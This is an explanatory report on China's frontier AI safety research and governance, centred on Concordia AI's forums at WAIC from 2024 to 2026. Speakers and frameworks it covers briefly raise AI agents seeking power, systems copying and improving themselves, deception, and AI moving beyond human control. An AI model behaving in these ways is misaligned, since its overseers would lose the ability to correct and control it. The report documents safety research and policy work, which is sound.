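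A Peking University group called PAIR worked on training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's preferences between answers. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the model may trade one for the other. In the general form of PAIR's "safe RLHF", the developer maximises the expected reward E[*R*] while keeping the expected harm E[*C*] below a limit *d*.

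PAIR used this method to train a model, Beaver, which did better on safety than Alpaca, a Stanford model also built on Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca had very little safety training, so it was easy to beat on safety, and Concordia was unsure how promising the method was. PAIR followed with a dataset of human preferences, *BeaverTails* (2023), in July and a paper on the method, *Safe RLHF* (2023), in October.

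To measure how fast the field was growing, Concordia collected frontier AI safety papers from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found an average of 6 a month in the first seven months, which included WAIC, and nearly 15 a month in the next six.

The count includes only work on large models and on AI for scientific research, so it leaves out many safety papers about smaller systems. But it covers watermarks and deepfake detection as well as alignment, the most common subject, so a paper could count as frontier safety research without dealing with loss of control. The increase doesn't show that Chinese researchers were giving safety a larger share of their attention, because research on large models was growing quickly in general.

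## When did Concordia AI host a forum at WAIC, and what did it cover?

Concordia hosted the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC on 5 July 2024 and has hosted a forum there every year since. The 2024 speakers discussed safety research, testing, national rules and international cooperation. The technical experts largely agreed that nobody could yet guarantee an advanced model was safe. Speakers differed on how much to spend on the problem and whether rival countries needed to reach an agreement before acting.

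| WAIC | Concordia's forum | Most senior official at the conference |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 July 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Premier Li Qiang |
| 26–28 July 2025 | AI Safety and Governance Forum | Premier Li Qiang |
| 17–20 July 2026 | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum | President Xi Jinping |

### Two forums in late 2023

People could confuse the supposed WAIC forum with another 2023 forum in Shanghai on safety and alignment. The Shanghai AI Industry Association held "Large Model Safety and Alignment" on 19 November, with support from the science commission of the city's Xuhui district. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* describes the event without mentioning any Concordia involvement. Speakers discussed why models need to share human values and how to test them for robustness and invented facts.

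Concordia's own next forum on the subject was the sub-forum it chaired in Hong Kong on 9 December. The sub-forum's thirteen guests included a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic's head of global affairs. Concordia's WAIC forum seven months later had nearly the same title.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), then a Tsinghua professor, predicted at the forum that aligning a model would eventually take more computing power than training it. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist, argued that technical alignment could not replace governance, including outside audits. According to Concordia AI, the participants agreed that the risks of frontier AI could not be ignored even if they were speculative. Concordia also released a draft report on best practices for developers, which it had written with Tsinghua institutes and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that Zhou would soon lead.

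### What the 2024 speakers said about safety methods

The WAIC forum had more official support. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened it and promised that the city would explore testing for large models and support safety researchers. Concordia AI lists the speakers but doesn't say which took part by video.

Yoshua Bengio presented the interim version of an international scientific report on advanced AI and stressed how far technical methods fall short of reducing the risks. He wanted countries to agree on risk thresholds and early warnings, and developers to invest in systems that are safe by design.

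Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that existing alignment methods are fragile under adversarial attack. She saw promise in "activation steering". As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers can compare these numbers for, say, honest and dishonest answers to find a direction, *v*, that seems to represent honesty. They then replace *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model is running, where α controls the size of the change. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it. But *v* may capture only part of what people mean by honesty, and a large α can make the model worse at other things. Song also wanted systems with provable guarantees, as Max Tegmark had in Beijing a year earlier.

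In the discussion that followed, all the panellists agreed that current alignment techniques could not ensure safety. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Song worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because an agent might seek power as a step towards some harmless goal. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wanted to look for signs of harmful behaviour inside the model. Press reports of WAIC 2023 hardly mentioned any of this.

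At the panel on testing, Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that researchers still had a limited understanding of the risks of large models, and participants agreed that existing tests were ad hoc. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that testers should allow for the effect of small changes in a prompt and examine whole systems as well as the models inside them. He said they should also measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do by other means. A model that only repeats instructions anyone can find with a web search adds little risk.

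Wei Kai of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, presented its AI Safety Benchmark, which tests models on social ethics and on "red lines" they must not cross. He thought independent testers could reduce the cost of safety for the whole industry. For that to work across borders, countries would need to agree on what their tests mean, and Meserole called for a shared vocabulary.

### How much effort should go into safety?

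Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu, had helped convene the 2023 scientists' dialogue at Ditchley Park. He proposed five measures at the WAIC forum:

- governing AI systems in tiers
- finding ways to identify AI-generated content
- spending 10% of AI research and development effort on safety and security
- setting red lines for developing and using AI
- improving communication between countries

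Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a much larger share, one-third. Zhou Bowen, by then director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which development should stay close to the diagonal of a graph with a system's capability on one axis and its safety on the other, where the two are equal. His colleague Wang Yingchun explained this as progress at a ratio of roughly 1:1.

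The law is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how each axis is scaled. If safety is the harder problem, as Zhou had suggested in Hong Kong, a developer might also have to spend more than half its budget on safety to keep the two advancing equally. Zhang's 10% would be easier to check, though a company could meet it by relabelling ordinary quality control as safety research.

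A year later, Zhou's laboratory and Concordia published something more usable, a framework for managing frontier AI risks. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The accompanying technical report gives results for 18 models tested against them. Developers can use thresholds like these without putting a number on a model's overall safety.

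### Zhang Linghan's case against risk-based rules

Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor and member of a United Nations advisory body on AI, criticised the "risk-based" approach to regulation, in which the legal requirements for a system depend on how dangerous it is. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. She said that China had a "value-based" strategy, which separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones and accounts for both short-term and long-term needs. It covers the safe development of AI, the services built on it and the underlying infrastructure. She said that because China was a "leading follower" in AI, its rules had to help the technology develop while making clear who was legally responsible.

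The contrast with Europe is less sharp than it sounds, because deciding which risks are immediate already involves judging risk. Chinese policy was also less uniform than Zhang Linghan suggested. Guangdong province had proposed supervising AI applications in high, medium and low-risk tiers in November 2023, and Zhang Ya-Qin recommended tiers at the same WAIC forum. Zhang Linghan's argument works better as one about priorities, since a country that is behind in AI has more to lose from regulating harms that may never happen, but it gets weaker as Chinese models catch up.

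### Safety by agreement or in parallel

Several speakers wanted international agreements. Duncan Cass-Beggs, from a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which countries first agree on general principles and later negotiate detailed protocols on specific dangers. Robert Trager of Oxford wanted common safety standards, with an international reporting system to encourage countries to adopt them.

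Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, doubted that national leaders would agree soon. He preferred "safety in parallel" to "safety by agreement". Chinese and American experts would begin by comparing best practices, and each country could improve its own safety without waiting for the other. A formal agreement might come later.

Sheehan's plan can start under bad political conditions, which is a large advantage. It works best for measures a country would want anyway, such as stopping its own models from helping terrorists. It does much less about competition, because a government that slows down its companies has no assurance that its rival will do the same. That assurance would require some kind of agreement, and probably verification.

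The government dialogue on AI that Xi and President Biden had announced in November 2023 was already in difficulty. At the WAIC forum, Xue Lan (薛澜) of Tsinghua and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledged that China and the United States might have expected different things from it. They saw value in unofficial meetings between experts. According to Concordia AI, the two countries launched an AI dialogue in May 2026.

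### Who built China's safety network

In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's equivalent of the safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

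*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, gives the fullest account of the institute's origins. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit a small group of well-connected people, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. International statements and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park then made the subject more respectable in Chinese policy circles, and the British and American institutes gave the group models to copy.

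At the BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic when Tegmark brought up the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, but didn't say which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute. A coalition meant the government didn't have to choose between them. Concordia has a minor part in this history because it had begun to organise safety discussions in China.

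Singer and colleagues doubted that CnAISDA would have much effect inside China. It appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Some members tested models, but CnAISDA itself did not. Its website seemed to exist only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. They concluded that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's domestic priority was economic growth. This is persuasive, because an organisation meant to supervise Chinese developers would presumably have a website in Chinese.

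They did find signs of influence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments similar to the ones developers had made at a summit in Seoul. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for risk warnings and emergency response. The study ends by recommending that each country adopt shared safety ideas on its own, which is close to Sheehan's "safety in parallel". Sheehan had commented on drafts of the study, so the recommendation is not an independent endorsement of his idea.

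### WAIC 2025 as a test

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 WAIC as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, and the results were mixed. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety. According to Concordia AI, it was the first of WAIC's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An official of the state planning agency said publicly that CnAISDA had government support, which no official had confirmed before. At the main forum, Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, said that AI might develop beyond human control once it managed its own training.

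The commitments were less impressive. Five more companies signed up, and the new text included a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but it didn't define those risks and dropped an earlier reference to agents and robots. The companies' descriptions of what they were doing remained generic. Premier Li said much the same in public as he had in 2024. WAIC also released a 13-point plan for global AI governance, with proposals for shared safety tests and emergency response, but no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

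Safety became more prominent at the top level of WAIC but took up little more of the programme. Concordia counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024, out of more than 100 in total. The count combines safety with governance in general, so it doesn't measure how often people discussed loss of control.

Geoffrey Hinton attended in 2025. Concordia believed this was his first visit to China, and if so, he must have closed the June 2023 forum in Beijing by video.

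### WAIC 2026 and the turn to agents

Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026, his first time attending WAIC in person (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). The conference had 158 forums (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026). The most common forum subject was applications of AI, followed by computing power, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone (2026).

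Concordia held its forum on 19 July. A state television report, carried by the financial news outlet Yicai as *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), lists three themes: monitoring frontier AI risks, handling emergencies in which people lose control of agents, and managing frontier risks globally. Because of agents, developers who had worried mainly about what a model might write now also had to worry about what it might do with somebody's computer or bank account. Bengio told the forum that safeguards might still be improving more slowly than capabilities.

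At the forum, Concordia released the second version of a platform that monitors more than 80 models from 16 companies. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Economic Information Daily's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). By comparison, Ant Group's testing platform at WAIC 2023 dealt mostly with privacy, illegal content and bias. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These are Concordia's own indices, so the size of the increase depends partly on how it combines the tests.

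Opinions differed on open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify it, and nobody can take it back. Fu Ying had argued in 2025 that openness makes problems easier to find, while Bengio had warned that it could lead to catastrophe. At another WAIC forum in 2026, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge suggested a compromise in which developers would remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from the training data, and cloud companies would check the identity of users who want access to high-risk capabilities. Science and Technology Daily's *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (2026) reports both proposals. Filtering the training data is more useful for open models, because people can run a downloaded model on their own machines, where no cloud company can check who they are.

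Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, but he also spoke of "loss of control" (失控). Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, knew of no earlier case in which he had used the phrase about AI specifically. She wrote this in *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project. The phrase was more specific than the "controllable" AI that Chinese officials had long asked for, which can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati still wasn't sure that Xi meant the alignment problems that worry safety researchers.

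In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change to the progress of Chinese models, because officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged behind. Lu noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models and that words might not lead to action. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also writing in the collection, expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI.
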